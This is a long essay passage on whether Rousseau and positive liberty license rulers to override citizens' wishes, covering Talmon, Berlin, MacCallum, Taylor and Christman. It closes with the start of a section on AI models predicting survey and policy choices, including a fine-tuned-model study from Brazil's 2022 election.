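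Even Talmon's ally Isaiah Berlin, who had been discussing the subject with him since 1947, had doubts. In a letter of 30 December 1952, which Brooke prints, Berlin wrote that they both thought Rousseau was in a sense the father of totalitarianism, and asked, "Why do we think this?" He granted that it is reasonable to ask citizens to put selfish interests aside, and that minorities have to accept majority decisions in any democratic assembly. He still objected to Rousseau's confidence that political questions have objectively true answers and that he had a sure method of finding them, and to his picture of the community as a living body. Berlin was not certain that these were the only reasons for their view.

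Brooke suspects that Rousseau's critics were partly answering late nineteenth-century philosophers such as T. H. Green and Bernard Bosanquet, against whom Berlin's teachers had rebelled. The "real wills" and "true selves" that the critics found in Rousseau came from these philosophers. In *Aspects of Rousseau's Political Thought*, Kateb (1961) described the totalitarian reading as "slanders" and held Talmon mainly responsible for making it fashionable.

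John Chapman had reached a more mixed verdict in *Rousseau: Totalitarian or Liberal?* (1956). He saw the general will as a way for free citizens to reason about what is right, but found totalitarian implications in some of Rousseau's plans for turning people into citizens. Ralph Leigh, who edited Rousseau's letters, defended him in a 1964 essay on liberty and authority in *The Social Contract*. Robert Wokler argued in 1998 that Hegel had overlooked the abbé Sieyès, who did much to establish the National Assembly of 1789 as the nation's representative. On Wokler's account, the revolutionaries who gave sovereignty to an assembly of deputies were following Sieyès rather than Rousseau.

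Rousseau's defenders can find plenty of evidence in his own writing. In a chapter on the limits of sovereign power, he says that people give up only as much of their powers, goods and liberty as the community needs. In the *Discourse on Political Economy*, he says that allowing a government to sacrifice an innocent man for the good of the many is one of tyranny's most detestable rules. He also expected an age of revolutions in Europe and, as Brooke notes, thought no good would come of them.

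More recent defenders make a philosophical case, which Scott traces to a 1932 study by Ernst Cassirer that read Rousseau as a forerunner of Kant. Scott places John Rawls, Joshua Cohen and Neuhouser in the same line. They describe a state whose purpose is to let equal citizens make laws for themselves by reasoning about their common good, not one that tries to absorb the individual. As Hatch reports Cohen's view, these citizens keep their private interests, put the common good first only where it is relevant, and must have reasonable confidence that their institutions serve it. Neuhouser emphasises that the laws should keep inequality from growing so large that some people depend on others.

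Scott objects that such readings separate Rousseau's principles from his psychology, and so from the training of citizens' feelings, which Rousseau considered as necessary as the vote. Cohen and Neuhouser may be right about what makes a law legitimate in Rousseau's theory and still make the theory look more liberal than it is by leaving out how he would shape citizens.

### What the critics can still say

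An important weakness in Rousseau's limits on the sovereign is that the sovereign alone judges what the community needs. He also says that no fundamental law can bind the people as a body, not even the social contract. Suppose that 999 of the reservoir town's 1,000 voters pass a law against criticising the reservoir in public. The law comes from all and applies to all. Constant would call it illegitimate whatever the margin. A follower of Rousseau could argue that the majority has misunderstood the common good, and may well be right, but the one remaining critic has no higher authority to appeal to.

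Rousseau might answer that someone has to decide what counts as a violation of rights, and that whoever makes the final decision is the real sovereign. This is a fair objection to Constant, who never says who should decide. But a court that can only strike down laws has much less power than an assembly that can make any general law.

Rousseau does not clearly protect debate either. He says nobody can take away a citizen's vote, but about the right to speak and make proposals he says only that governments try to keep it for themselves and that the subject would need its own treatise. Berlin, in his letter to Talmon, credited him with guaranteeing free speech in the assembly, but *The Social Contract* contains no such guarantee. Rousseau also wrote that long debates and quarrels are a sign that private interests are winning and the state is in decline, and any ruler could quote that against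 an opposition. The political scientist Matt Qvortrup places him closer to James Madison than to revolutionaries. Rousseau's second-best remedy for factions, having many of similar size, does resemble Madison's, but Madison expected factions in every free country, while Rousseau hoped to do without them.

The civil religion, with its compulsory creed, is the hardest part of Rousseau's theory to defend. As Talmon explains, Helvétius and Holbach believed that people who knew what was right would do it if the laws were properly arranged, but Rousseau had a deeper sense of sin and wanted people to fear God as well. He kept the creed short and said that subjects answer to the sovereign for their opinions only so far as these matter to the community, but again the sovereign decides how far they matter.

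### Meaning, use and cause

Rousseau's critics and defenders often argue about different questions because they don't distinguish between what he meant, what his words allowed others to say, and what his ideas caused.

The evidence about what Rousseau meant favours his defenders on the main charge. He wanted an assembly of equal citizens to have absolute authority to make general laws, and he denied that authority to everyone else, including any party or leader. That is not a theory of totalitarian rule, but it is not liberal in Constant's sense either, because a citizen has no rights that the assembly must respect when it gets the common good wrong.

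Almost anyone could use Rousseau's language for their own ends. Patrick Riley shows in *The General Will Before Rousseau* that "general will" was an established term in seventeenth-century France, mainly in theology. The *Editors' Introduction* to a modern volume on the idea recounts that Sieyès used it in 1789 to claim sovereignty for the commoners, and that even Louis XVI used it. But Rousseau's version is especially convenient for a ruler who wants to dispense with the assembly. The ruler need only repeat that the general will is always right and the people are often deceived, and leave out Rousseau's rule that nobody else can will on their behalf. Constant's word "pretext" fits this use. Rousseau did not authorize the shortened version, though his taste for paradox made it easy to produce.

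The claim that Rousseau's ideas caused totalitarian rule has the weakest support. Talmon says he is studying a state of mind, and he sets aside modern industry and technology, which also concentrate power. Such a study can show that a belief existed and spread, but not how much of what followed was due to it. His 1952 volume also ends with Babeuf, long before any modern one-party state. Even Babeuf's debt to Rousseau is limited. Talmon reports that Babeuf's "Bible" was Morelly's book, which Babeuf thought Diderot had written. Rousseau, unlike Babeuf, had called property the most sacred of citizens' rights.

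At most, Rousseau's language seems to have influenced how some revolutionaries justified coercion, and perhaps how they came to see opponents as traitors. It did not commit them to a particular policy. In a letter from late 1792 that Talmon quotes, the Girondin deputy Jean-Baptiste Salle appealed to "the spirit of Rousseau himself" against colleagues who accepted no legal limits on the people's will. Salle also proposed letting the people decide the king's sentence. He was guillotined in June 1794, five weeks before Robespierre.

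## What did Berlin say goes wrong when freedom means self-mastery?

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin argues that an attractive idea of freedom, being one's own master, has repeatedly helped rulers to justify coercion. His argument does not depend on how far Rousseau was to blame for what others did with his words. Berlin gave the text in 1958 as his inaugural lecture as Oxford's professor of social and political theory, a post he had taken up the year before. He had the Cold War in mind, and he describes an "open war" between two systems of ideas about obedience. Ricciardi, in *Berlin on Liberty*, points out that the text condenses two earlier lecture series and gives a lay audience a broad overview rather than a close analysis. Several steps in the argument therefore need filling in.

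### Two questions about freedom

Negative liberty is the area in which a person can act without others interfering. Positive liberty is being one's own master, or having a share in governing oneself. Berlin separates them by asking "How far does government interfere with me?" and "Who governs me?"

Suppose a prince rules the reservoir town and lets everyone trade, worship and build as they like. The townspeople have a good deal of negative liberty but no say in government. They then replace him with an elected council, which imposes a curfew and bans fishing on Sundays. They now govern themselves but have less negative liberty. Berlin accepts that self-government may, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than other systems, but he denies that the two are necessarily connected.

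Berlin thinks other things matter besides negative liberty. He says a half-naked, sick peasant needs clothes or medicine before personal liberty, and the freedom of the strong must be limited to protect the weak. In a 1962 television interview, he gave two reasons he considered adequate for controlling people: they need other goods, such as security, and one person's freedom can destroy another's. But he insisted that a restriction is still a loss of freedom, even when it is worth it.

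He also thinks the wish for positive liberty is deep and reasonable. People want to be "a subject, not an object", and he sees this wish behind the most "morally just public movements of our time", including demands for national self-rule. He considers both kinds of liberty ultimate values, and thinks fully satisfying either means giving up some of the other.

### From self-mastery to obedience

The orchard owner resolves to stop drinking, gets drunk on Saturday, and says on Sunday that he was not himself. He feels that one part of him ought to rule and that another part rebelled. Philosophers have called the first part the real self, which is rational and takes the long view, and the second the empirical self, the person with the wishes he actually has. The distinction is harmless as long as he decides for himself which wishes should rule him.

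In the next step, someone tells the orchard owner that his true self is a greater whole, such as a nation, a class or a church, and that he is only a part of it. This whole is said to have a single will, and members who resist it are said to be like his craving for drink. Berlin suggests that people find this appealing partly because they want recognition, and may prefer rough treatment from rulers of their own group to good treatment from outsiders who look down on them. He regards this as a wish for solidarity and status, which people easily mistake for a wish to be free.

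Berlin starts from Kant to show how a ruler might come to speak for a nation. Kant called paternalism "the greatest despotism imaginable", but he conceded that a law takes away none of my rational freedom if I would approve of it as a rational being. A ruler cannot ask everyone about every law, so he consults his own reason. If reason is the same in everyone, other people must, as rational beings, approve of the same laws he does. Anyone who objects is to that extent irrational, and the ruler can suppress the objection in the name of the objector's own reason. Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher who began as a follower of Kant, wrote that "compulsion is also a kind of education."

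At the end of this process, a ruler coerces people and calls the result their freedom, which Ricciardi describes as an "inversion" of the word's meaning. But no one has to accept every step. The orchard owner can believe that he has a better self and deny that the nation is that self, or he can identify with the nation and deny that the ruler knows what it wants.

### Three things an official might say

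Engineers think a dam is about to fail, and a woman who lives below it refuses to leave her farmhouse. An official carries her out while she holds on to the door frame. He might say that leaving is good for her, that she would agree to leave if she understood the engineers' report, or that she already wills to leave.

The first statement is about her interests. The second is about what she would choose if she knew more, and it could well be true. The third is about what she is choosing now, and it does not follow from the second. I would have sold my house if I had known about the damp, but I have not sold it. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what a person would choose if he were something he is not with what he "actually seeks and chooses".

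An official who makes either of the first two statements admits that he overrode her, so he has to explain why he trusted the engineers and why he could not wait until morning. If the dam holds, he may owe her an apology and compensation for the animals she left behind. If he instead says that she willed to leave, he can record that he helped a resident carry out her decision. On that account he coerced no one, so he has nothing to justify or compensate. He can also dismiss her shouting as coming from her empirical self. A ruler who reasons like this can, in Berlin's words, "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies".

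One of Berlin's examples shows that the third statement is not always absurd. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal, thought it acceptable to stop a man from stepping onto a bridge that is about to collapse if there is no time to warn him, since he cannot want to fall into the river. The claim that the man does not want to cross is almost literally true. Berlin does not explain how this case differs from the impersonation. One plausible difference is that the man can confirm or deny the claim a minute later, once he knows about the bridge, while the woman has already heard the warning and still refuses. Charles Taylor and others have since argued that people can be wrong about their own purposes in less obvious ways.

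### What Berlin conceded

Berlin objects to saying that no one coerced the woman, but he doesn't say that the official should have left her in her house. He thinks it "possible, and at times justifiable", to coerce people for goals such as justice or public health, which they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. His examples include compulsory schooling and protection against smallpox. Such coercion may even increase a person's liberty later, and the woman will have more choices if she survives the flood.

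Berlin also concedes that a ruler can abuse negative liberty in the same way. Suppose the town closes its taverns and claims that it has interfered with nobody, because the craving for drink was never part of the drinkers' real selves. The town still describes freedom as non-interference, but it now counts only interference with the real self. Berlin concludes that anyone who can manipulate the definition of a person can make freedom mean whatever he wishes.

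Berlin presents the slide from self-mastery to tyranny as a historical tendency rather than a logical necessity. He claims that positive liberty has "lent itself more easily" to splitting the person in two. The metaphor of self-mastery encourages this split because it already suggests a part that commands and a part that obeys. Spisiak (2023), in a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, describes Berlin as looking for a "less pervertible" concept of liberty. That aim is modest if every concept can be perverted to some extent.

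Berlin's claim that positive liberty is the more dangerous idea is a historical one, but his lecture supports it mostly with quotations from philosophers. Spinoza wrote that children who have to obey orders in their own interest are not slaves. Locke thought that laws which keep us out of bogs and off precipices hardly deserve to be called confinement. These quotations show how easily people who were not tyrants came to think this way, but they don't show that tyrants needed the idea. Robespierre is better evidence, since he told the Convention that the laws of justice are engraved even in the heart of a tyrant who denies them. But he also defended the government's powers by pointing to the war. To establish his claim, Berlin would have to compare how often rulers have abused positive and negative liberty, which he does not attempt.

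### Whether all true values fit together

The ruler who consulted only his own reason needed grounds for thinking that it represented everyone's. Berlin finds them in an assumption he traces back to ancient Greece, that every genuine question has one true answer. On this view, since two truths cannot contradict each other, the answers to all moral and political questions must fit together. The aims of rational people therefore form a single harmonious pattern, which some people can see more clearly than others. Conflict arises only because some people are not yet rational, and once everyone is, they will all obey the same laws and be completely free.

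Berlin rejects this in favour of value pluralism, the view that there are many ultimate values, some of which conflict in principle, and no single scale that ranks them all. Suppose the reservoir would flood a valley with fourteen farms and an old graveyard. A woman who votes against it may know the drought figures as well as the mayor does and care more about the valley. At least one of them must be mistaken if all true values fit together, but if Berlin is right, possibly neither is. The town has to give up one good thing for another, and there may be no correct answer that everyone's real self would agree on.

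This is also why choice matters so much to Berlin. If a perfect society could satisfy every good aim, people would no longer have to choose between them, and almost any sacrifice of freedom might seem worthwhile to bring that society closer. *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Reformation* (Steinmetz, 2024) presents him as a reformer of liberalism who reacted against the hope that reason and science could settle such questions. At the start of the lecture, Berlin says that where people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and "experts or machines" could settle those.

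Pluralism is a good reply to a mayor who thinks dissent must be a mistake. It is less effective against one who admits that water and the valley conflict but claims to know which the town, deep down, prefers. He does not need to assume that all values harmonise, because he claims only to know how these particular people rank them. That assumption does not always lead to coercion either. Bentham judged everything by happiness, yet Berlin credits him with insisting, almost alone, that "Every law is an infraction of liberty".

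Pluralism also doesn't show that negative liberty should win when values conflict, since negative liberty is only one of those values. Berlin says this himself, and weighs it against equality, justice and public order. He wants some limits that no majority or ruler may cross, such as a ban on punishing people without trial. But he defends those limits by saying that people have accepted them so widely and for so long that they have become part of what we mean by a normal human being. This argument is separate from pluralism, and it is somewhat fragile because people have also long accepted some cruel practices.

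### Hegel, Bosanquet and Green

Besides Fichte, Berlin's main targets were Hegel and the British idealists, late nineteenth-century philosophers influenced by Hegel. Berlin says that Hegel, F. H. Bradley and Bernard Bosanquet assured us that "by obeying the rational man we obey ourselves". He puts T. H. Green in the same tradition but describes Green's liberalism as "mild and humane".

Bosanquet fits the description best. In *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899), he distinguished a person's actual will from their real will. He argued that what I want at this moment has to be corrected by what I want at other times and then harmonised with what other people want. I might not recognise the result, but Bosanquet still considered it my will, and he thought the state embodied it. This is very close to what Berlin calls impersonation. But Bosanquet wanted the state to use compulsion only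 to remove obstacles to a good life, not to force people to be good, because an action loses its moral value when someone does it out of fear.

Green has more reason to object to Berlin's critique. In an 1881 lecture on freedom of contract, he described freedom as a positive power to do or enjoy something worth doing or enjoying, in common with others. He used this definition to defend laws that limited what employers could demand of their workers, and he also said that people who act under compulsion are not free. He argued that a factory law gave workers a better life and more power over it, and this argument did not depend on claiming that the factory owner secretly wanted the law. In a footnote to *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin calls Green a genuine liberal but warns that a tyrant could use his formula. This warning is roughly what Constant said about Rousseau, and it is a much weaker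 charge than impersonation.

Hegel is harder to classify. He thought that people find freedom in rational institutions, and a ruler could use that idea to present obedience as freedom. But in his account of the Terror, he attacked a faction for treating its own will as everyone's.

Berlin knew the idealists partly through opponents such as H. A. Prichard, whose lectures on Green he attended at Oxford in 1930, according to Brooke. This may be why Berlin treats such different writers as a single line of thought.

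### Rousseau on the radio

Six years before the Oxford lecture, Berlin (1952) made a similar case against Rousseau in a talk for *Freedom and Its Betrayal*, a BBC radio series on six "enemies of human liberty". Wolfson College, Oxford's *Freedom and its Betrayal* lists the other five as Helvétius, Fichte, Hegel, Henri de Saint-Simon and Joseph de Maistre.

In his talk on Rousseau, Berlin asks how people can be completely free and still obey the rules of a society. Rousseau's answer, as Berlin reads him, is to make them love the rules. Berlin says in *Freedom and Its Betrayal* that if a man chooses his chains because they express his own nature, "then the chains are no longer chains". The state then needs citizens who want to be bound together exactly as it would otherwise bind them by force.

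This description fits Emile's tutor and much of what the Legislator does. It fits the assembly less well, because citizens there vote on the laws and may reject them. Brooke also complains that Berlin's use of "forced to be free" has "literally nothing to do with the argument" Rousseau was making, which was about people who enjoy a citizen's rights but refuse the duties.

Brooke thinks Berlin never decided which Rousseau he was attacking. Berlin took the picture of Rousseau as a strict rationalist from the idealists and their critics, and the picture of him as a man of feeling and imagination from the American critic Irving Babbitt. Both appear in the radio talk, where Berlin describes Rousseau's logic as a "strait-jacket" over a "burning, almost lunatic vision". Some of Berlin's evidence is also poorly sourced. Henry Hardy says in the notes to *Freedom and Its Betrayal* that he could not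 trace a few of the apparent quotations in the lectures.

In *Why Would Berlin Mischaracterize Rousseau?*, McGuire argues that Berlin relied too heavily on *The Social Contract* and should have paid more attention to the *Discourse on Political Economy*. Reading the *Discourse* would help Rousseau less than McGuire suggests, because Rousseau also wrote there that leaders need only be just to be sure of following the general will.

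In 1958 Berlin added a better criticism of Rousseau, which comes from Constant. He said that for Rousseau, liberty means every full member of society has a share in a public power that may interfere with every part of each citizen's life. This objection does not depend on anyone having a hidden "real" self. A majority can outvote the woman below the dam and have her removed while admitting that she disagrees. Berlin discusses both this danger and the impersonation under the name of positive liberty, although people can want a vote without believing in a real self.

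### The corrections of 1969

Berlin revised the lecture for *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) and wrote a long introduction to the book. Ricciardi names Richard Wollheim and Gerald MacCallum among the early critics Berlin felt obliged to answer.

Berlin's most important correction concerned negative liberty. In 1958 he had defined it as the area in which a man can do what he wants. On that definition, people can become freer by wanting less, so a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want very little. Berlin had ridiculed the idea of gaining freedom this way in the same lecture, comparing it to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off, and he admitted that he had contradicted himself. In the revised text he wrote instead of what a person "is able to do or be", and in the introduction he compared freedom to the number of doors that stand open, whether or not anyone wants to go through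 them.

The correction also strengthens Berlin's case against impersonation, though he does not say so. If freedom depends on satisfying desires, a ruler can replace a person's actual desires with those of the real self and report that the person is free. This substitution fails if freedom depends on which doors are open, because a locked door stays locked whatever the real self wants. But someone still has to decide which doors matter. In his footnote on measuring freedom, Berlin counts how important each possibility is in a person's plan of life, and a ruler could claim to know that better than the person does.

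In the introduction, Berlin also distinguished liberty from the conditions for using it. He wrote that a man too poor or ignorant to use his legal rights still has them, but they may be worth nothing to him. He thought he should have said more plainly that unrestrained economic competition had done terrible harm, and that its defenders had used negative liberty to excuse it. He repeated that positive liberty, understood as an answer to who governs, is a valid aim for everyone. He had concentrated on its abuses because he thought they were the greater danger at the time, when extreme individualism no longer seemed to be growing in influence.

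## Can positive liberty be defended without letting rulers override people's wishes?

Berlin later said that he had never meant to attack positive liberty itself. *Unstable Equilibrium* (Cole, 2017) quotes an interview in which he said that positive liberty is about the question "Who is in charge, myself or some external agency?" He said that control by an external agency violates positive liberty in its proper form. By this definition, a mayor who builds the reservoir against the town's vote takes positive liberty away from the townspeople, whatever he says about their true will.

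Philosophers who defend positive liberty would mostly agree that rulers should not override people's wishes. But they also think that fear, ignorance or upbringing can keep people from being in charge of themselves, even when nobody interferes with them. A ruler can then claim that overriding people's wishes helps them take charge of themselves.

### An agent, an obstacle and an aim

MacCallum (1967) argued in *Negative and Positive Freedom* that there is only one concept of freedom. Whenever we call someone free, we mean that an agent is free from some obstacle and free to do or become something, even if we leave part of this unsaid. "Free beer" is beer that people are free to drink without paying. "Freedom from hunger" leaves out what people would be free to do, which is eat. Politicians who promise it want to remove the economic and political barriers that keep people hungry who are trying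 to eat. They do not mean to stop anyone from dieting or going on hunger strike.

If this is right, every case of freedom involves both "freedom from" and "freedom to", so they cannot be two kinds of freedom. People who seem to disagree about what freedom is may really disagree about who the agent is or what counts as an obstacle. MacCallum compares this to saying that an apple's seeds, rather than the apple, are to the left of something. The subject of the sentence changes, but the meaning of "to the left of" does not.

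The woman in the farmhouse below the dam would say that the official who carries her out is stopping her from staying at home. If he says that he has freed her, he must mean roughly that her rational self is now free to go on living because panic no longer prevents it. He then has to explain why the rational self is the agent whose freedom matters, and why her panic counts as an obstacle but being carried out by force does not.

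MacCallum describes a restraint that makes a man freer, and his example doesn't depend on the idea of a rational self. A town where cars have always had right of way introduces crosswalks. Smith may no longer cross wherever he likes, but on a crosswalk he no longer has to give way to cars. It would be much harder to defend the claim that, because Smith would want to use the crosswalk if he were reasonable, the rule doesn't restrain him at all. MacCallum thinks people who argue this way tend to confuse whether an interference is legitimate with whether it is an interference, and the official who records that he coerced no one makes the same mistake.

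Berlin's worry still applies under this analysis. He feared that rulers would replace a person with a "real self", and the three-part formula makes that replacement easier to notice but does not rule it out. MacCallum said that whether we should identify people with their reason, or with their nation, depends on arguments he had no room to assess.

In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Quentin Skinner doubts that MacCallum's formula covers every intelligible idea of freedom. He argues that it does not fit idealists such as Green and Bosanquet, for whom a free person is someone who has realised the best in himself. In their view, a man who had every opportunity to do this and faced no obstacles, but never did it, would not yet be free.

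### Being wrong about oneself

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor also thinks freedom is partly something people exercise. His essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979) is probably the best-known reply to Berlin. Taylor compares London with Albania, whose communist government had banned religion. London has many more traffic lights, and they stop people several times a day, whereas a ban on public worship might stop a believer only once a week. Counting the acts that someone prevents might therefore make Albania seem freer. Albania is obviously not freer, because worship matters more to people than driving through a junction without waiting.

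Berlin could accept this, since he also thought some options matter more than others. Taylor then argues that some obstacles to freedom are inside us. RSA's *Broken Britain unhappy Britain Charles Taylor to the rescue* (2011) retells his example of a person whose spite keeps damaging a relationship with someone he loves. When this person says something cruel, he is doing what he wants at that moment, but he knows he is being spiteful and wishes he could stop. Taylor thinks the person could lose the spite without losing any part of who he is, so it limits his freedom much as an external obstacle would.

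Taylor argues that if the spiteful man can recognise that one of his desires works against his purposes, he may have other such desires that he has not recognised, so he is not the final authority on whether he is free. This step worried liberals, since a ruler might conclude that someone else must be the final authority. Taylor rejects that conclusion. He accepts that people who know us intimately, and are wiser than we are, can advise us. But he argues that no official body could have a doctrine for putting everyone on the right path, because any such doctrine would fail if people really differ in what fulfils them.

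The refusal is consistent with the rest of his argument. I can be wrong about whether I locked my front door, and my neighbour may know better, but the house is still mine. If people can be wrong about their purposes, it follows only that there is something for them to get wrong. A ruler who wants to overrule them must also show that he reliably knows the right answer, and that knowing it entitles him to decide. The example of the spiteful man supports neither claim.

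However, Taylor's reason for refusing does not follow from the rest of his argument. Someone could agree with everything he says about spite and still believe that one way of life is best for everyone. His reason also applies only to general doctrines. Emile's tutor, who had studied one boy for twenty years, did not need a theory that fitted all children. To rule out such a tutor as the final judge, Taylor would need a separate moral principle that even someone who knows what I really want may not decide for me.

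Berlin doubted that Taylor believed in human diversity as much as Taylor's refusal requires. In an introduction to a 1994 book about Taylor, quoted by Cole, he called Taylor "basically a teleologist", someone who thinks human beings have purposes by nature and can pursue them freely only in a rational society. "I wish I could believe this but I do not," Berlin wrote. If Berlin was right about Taylor, it is easier to imagine an official doctrine of human purposes, although people might still have to pursue the same broad purpose in different ways. *O que há de errado com a liberdade positiva?* goes further, claiming that Taylor's proposal leads to exactly the problems Berlin described. That claim is too strong, because a ruler would still have to show that he knows people's purposes and may act on them.

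In *Charles Taylor Against The Negative Sense Of Freedom*, Andrew Askland raises the more practical objection that Taylor fails to keep political freedom separate from personal freedom. If the right to vote were worth having only when it helped voters to realise themselves, we would have to examine everyone's self-deceptions before we could say that a town has free elections. Askland also points out that the law already judges people by outside standards without examining what they really want. A court can find a man's spiteful letter to a newspaper defamatory and make him pay without claiming that he never truly wanted to send it. So Taylor's insight about spite is no reason for the court to speak for the man's better self.

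### Where a desire came from

John Christman tried to state more exactly what makes a desire a person's own. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (1991), he imagines a woman whose culture fiercely taught her from childhood that women should aspire only to serve their husbands. She moves to a place where women can live independently. Her husband abuses her but says she may leave whenever she likes, and she still wants to stay. Christman thinks she is unfree, even though nobody is stopping her from leaving, because her upbringing never allowed her to weigh her values against reasonable alternatives.

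On his account, a desire is autonomous if it meets four conditions.

1. The person was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She did not resist that development when she considered it, or would not have resisted if she had considered it.
3. Her lack of resistance was not due to something that hinders reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she had chosen with a clear head to expose herself to it.
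4. Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational, in the sense that they contain no obvious contradictions.

These conditions do not require her to want any particular thing. A woman who had considered other ways of life and still chose to serve her husband would count as free. So would a confirmed egoist who ignores everyone else's interests, even if he is wrong about morality. Christman observes that we decide whether someone acted freely without waiting for philosophers to settle their moral disputes.

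This prevents a ruler from inferring people's true desires from a list of rational aims. Suppose the mayor argues that any rational person puts a secure water supply first, so the woman who voted to save the valley cannot really have wanted what she voted for. For Christman, the desire is hers if she can look back on how she came to love the valley and has no objection to it, whether or not water should come first.

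The account also deals with Berlin's complaint that people could become free by no longer wanting what they cannot have. If a slave's chains make him stop wanting to leave, he has not formed that attitude freely, so the chains still restrain him. Christman contrasts him with a monk who decided years ago never to leave his room, and says the monk loses no freedom if someone now chains the door. This is less convincing, because Berlin's later comparison of freedom to open doors suggests that the monk has lost some freedom but doesn't mind.

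Rulers might still try to use Christman's theory by claiming to know how people's desires were formed. He thought this unlikely, because an outsider would need to know more than the person does about how her beliefs and desires fit together, which he called a "practical impossibility". But that claim depends on the evidence outsiders have, so better evidence could make it false. Outside help could even be useful for some of his conditions. The woman from the oppressive culture may be a poor judge of whether she would have resisted her upbringing, and a psychologist who has met hundreds of women like her may be a better one. Christman also allows that some people might need therapy before they can examine their own motives.

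An expert of this kind could give reasons to doubt a desire but would find it much harder to identify the right one. Suppose the orchard owner prefers a flat water fee to a metered charge, a metered charge to rationing, and rationing to a flat fee. Anyone with a record of his choices could see that his preferences are circular. He could make them consistent by reversing any one of them, but each reversal would leave him with a different favourite. Similarly, a historian might show that most of the 600 opposed the reservoir only because a newspaper had lied to them for years. That would be a reason to doubt that the opposition was fully their own, but it would not show that they wanted a reservoir.

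According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), Christman's view implies that forcing someone to do particular things can never make her more free. That seems slightly too strong. If a husband were drugging his wife, officers who took her out of the house against her will might restore her ability to reflect. But they would then have to accept her decision, even if it was to go back.

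The encyclopedia also notes that a state could promote this kind of freedom without forcing anyone into a way of life, for example by paying for public education or subsidising activities that give people more options. Some liberals object even to this, because the taxes would come from people who might have spent the money differently. They think a government respects adults by taking their choices at face value, so they are willing to overlook some inner obstacles to freedom.

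In later work, Christman and others have looked at subtler pressures, such as customs that stigmatise certain identities or make it hard to reject accepted norms. This makes the theory more realistic, but it also leaves more to experts' judgment. Almost everyone grows up under some pressure of this kind, so a determined expert could cast doubt on almost any vote.

Christman also leaves open who should govern. He says that positive freedom, as he defines it, does not require taking part in democratic institutions, because much of what people care about does not come from the state. So people might be free in his sense under a ruler who left their desires alone and did what they wanted without asking them.

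### Means and votes

Garnett points out in *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition* that "positive freedom" refers to many apparently distinct goods, including collective self-determination and options that people can actually use. Some defenders of positive liberty care more about these social goods than about the individual's inner life.

The Canadian political theorist C. B. Macpherson took this approach in *Democratic Theory* (1973). He thought Berlin had used one name for three ideas, which were directing one's own life, having a share in political decisions, and being made to obey people who claim to be more rational. Macpherson thought the third did not follow from the first. In his view, philosophers arrived at it because they blamed most people for not developing their abilities, when the real obstacle was that others owned the land and tools they needed. For example, a labourer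 who works fourteen hours a day in an orchard may never learn to read well or speak at a meeting. Macpherson would want him to have access to land, or a say in how the orchard is run, so that he has the time and means to develop his abilities without anyone having to tell him what he truly wants.

Taylor makes a related argument in his essay "Atomism", which *Freedom Properly Understood* quotes. He writes that valuing freedom of choice means valuing it "as a human capacity", which requires us to become beings who can choose, rather than remain stuck in fear or superstition. People acquire this capacity from families, schools and a culture that encourages it, so anyone who values it has a reason to help sustain such institutions.

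But someone has to decide which powers are worth developing. Macpherson listed some, including rational understanding, moral judgment, friendship and artistic creation, and counted only those that people can develop without preventing others from developing theirs. Berlin would have found this too optimistic. The labourer may want to become a great orchard owner, or the town may have money for only a music school or a chapel. Macpherson's theory does not justify forcing music on anyone, but it lets whoever distributes the means of developing these powers favour some ways of life over others.

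Defenders of collective self-rule can answer the mayor most directly, by saying that the townspeople should make that choice themselves. For them, as *What's wrong with negative liberty* puts it, freedom lies "at least in part in collective control over the common life". If being free includes having a share in the decision, then by ignoring the ballot the mayor makes everyone less free, including the 400 who wanted a reservoir. Guessing correctly what they want does not make up for this, because he has still taken the decision from them.

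The best objection to equating freedom with collective self-rule is that some people may always lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permanent minority whose members take part in every vote and are still oppressed. If the valley's farmers lose every vote on water for twenty years, it would be odd to tell them that they are free because they voted. They need rights that a majority cannot remove. These rights are a form of negative liberty, so freedom must include more than collective self-rule.

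It can also be unclear who the "self" in self-rule is. Berlin explained colonised peoples' preference for local rulers as a wish for recognition. MacCallum thought this explanation was too quick, and that Berlin should have looked harder at the reasons for regarding rule by one's own people as self-rule. But people under a local tyrant are still ruled by someone else, and sharing his language or religion gives them no part in his decisions.

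### Who decides when people are wrong

Taylor, Christman and the defenders of collective self-rule share a positive ideal of self-government without giving an outside authority the right to decide its content. This defeats the claim that anyone who values self-mastery must eventually side with the mayor. Berlin's more modest claim, that positive liberty is easier for rulers to abuse, still holds. Under these theories, freedom still depends partly on whether people understand their purposes and how they came to have them, and a ruler can always claim to judge these things better than they do.

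The theories also need a rule about what anyone may do with such an answer. The simplest rule is to give it to the people concerned as a reason to think again. If the mayor can prove that the newspaper lied about the drought, he can publish the proof and ask the town to vote again. If the town again votes 600 to 400 against the reservoir, he may not build it, even if he is right about the drought.

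## How well can AI models predict what citizens want?

Christman thought it was practically impossible for an outsider to understand a person's desires better than that person does. Researchers can now test a simpler version of that claim by having an AI model predict how people will answer a question, then comparing the predictions with their actual answers. The mayor's argument needs evidence of this kind. The results so far depend heavily on how much information the model has and whether it predicts the town's total or each resident's answer.

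### From a person's traits to a digital twin

The simplest method is to describe a person to a language model and ask how that person would answer. The person might be a 52-year-old woman who lives in a small town, left school at sixteen and votes for the left. Researchers call a group of these simulated respondents a simulated or "silicon" sample. Another method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on real people's choices. If the model also has one person's past choices or answers, it can serve as that person's digital twin.

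Gudiño-Rosero's thesis includes a 2024 study, written with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo, that tested fine-tuned models. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website chose between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and 267 people made 8,719 choices. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants, then had them predict the other half's choices from traits such as age, education and political orientation. The best of the six models, all long since replaced by newer ones, was Llama 2, which was right 76.7 percent of the time. The next three were right about 70 percent of the time, while guessing would be right half the time.

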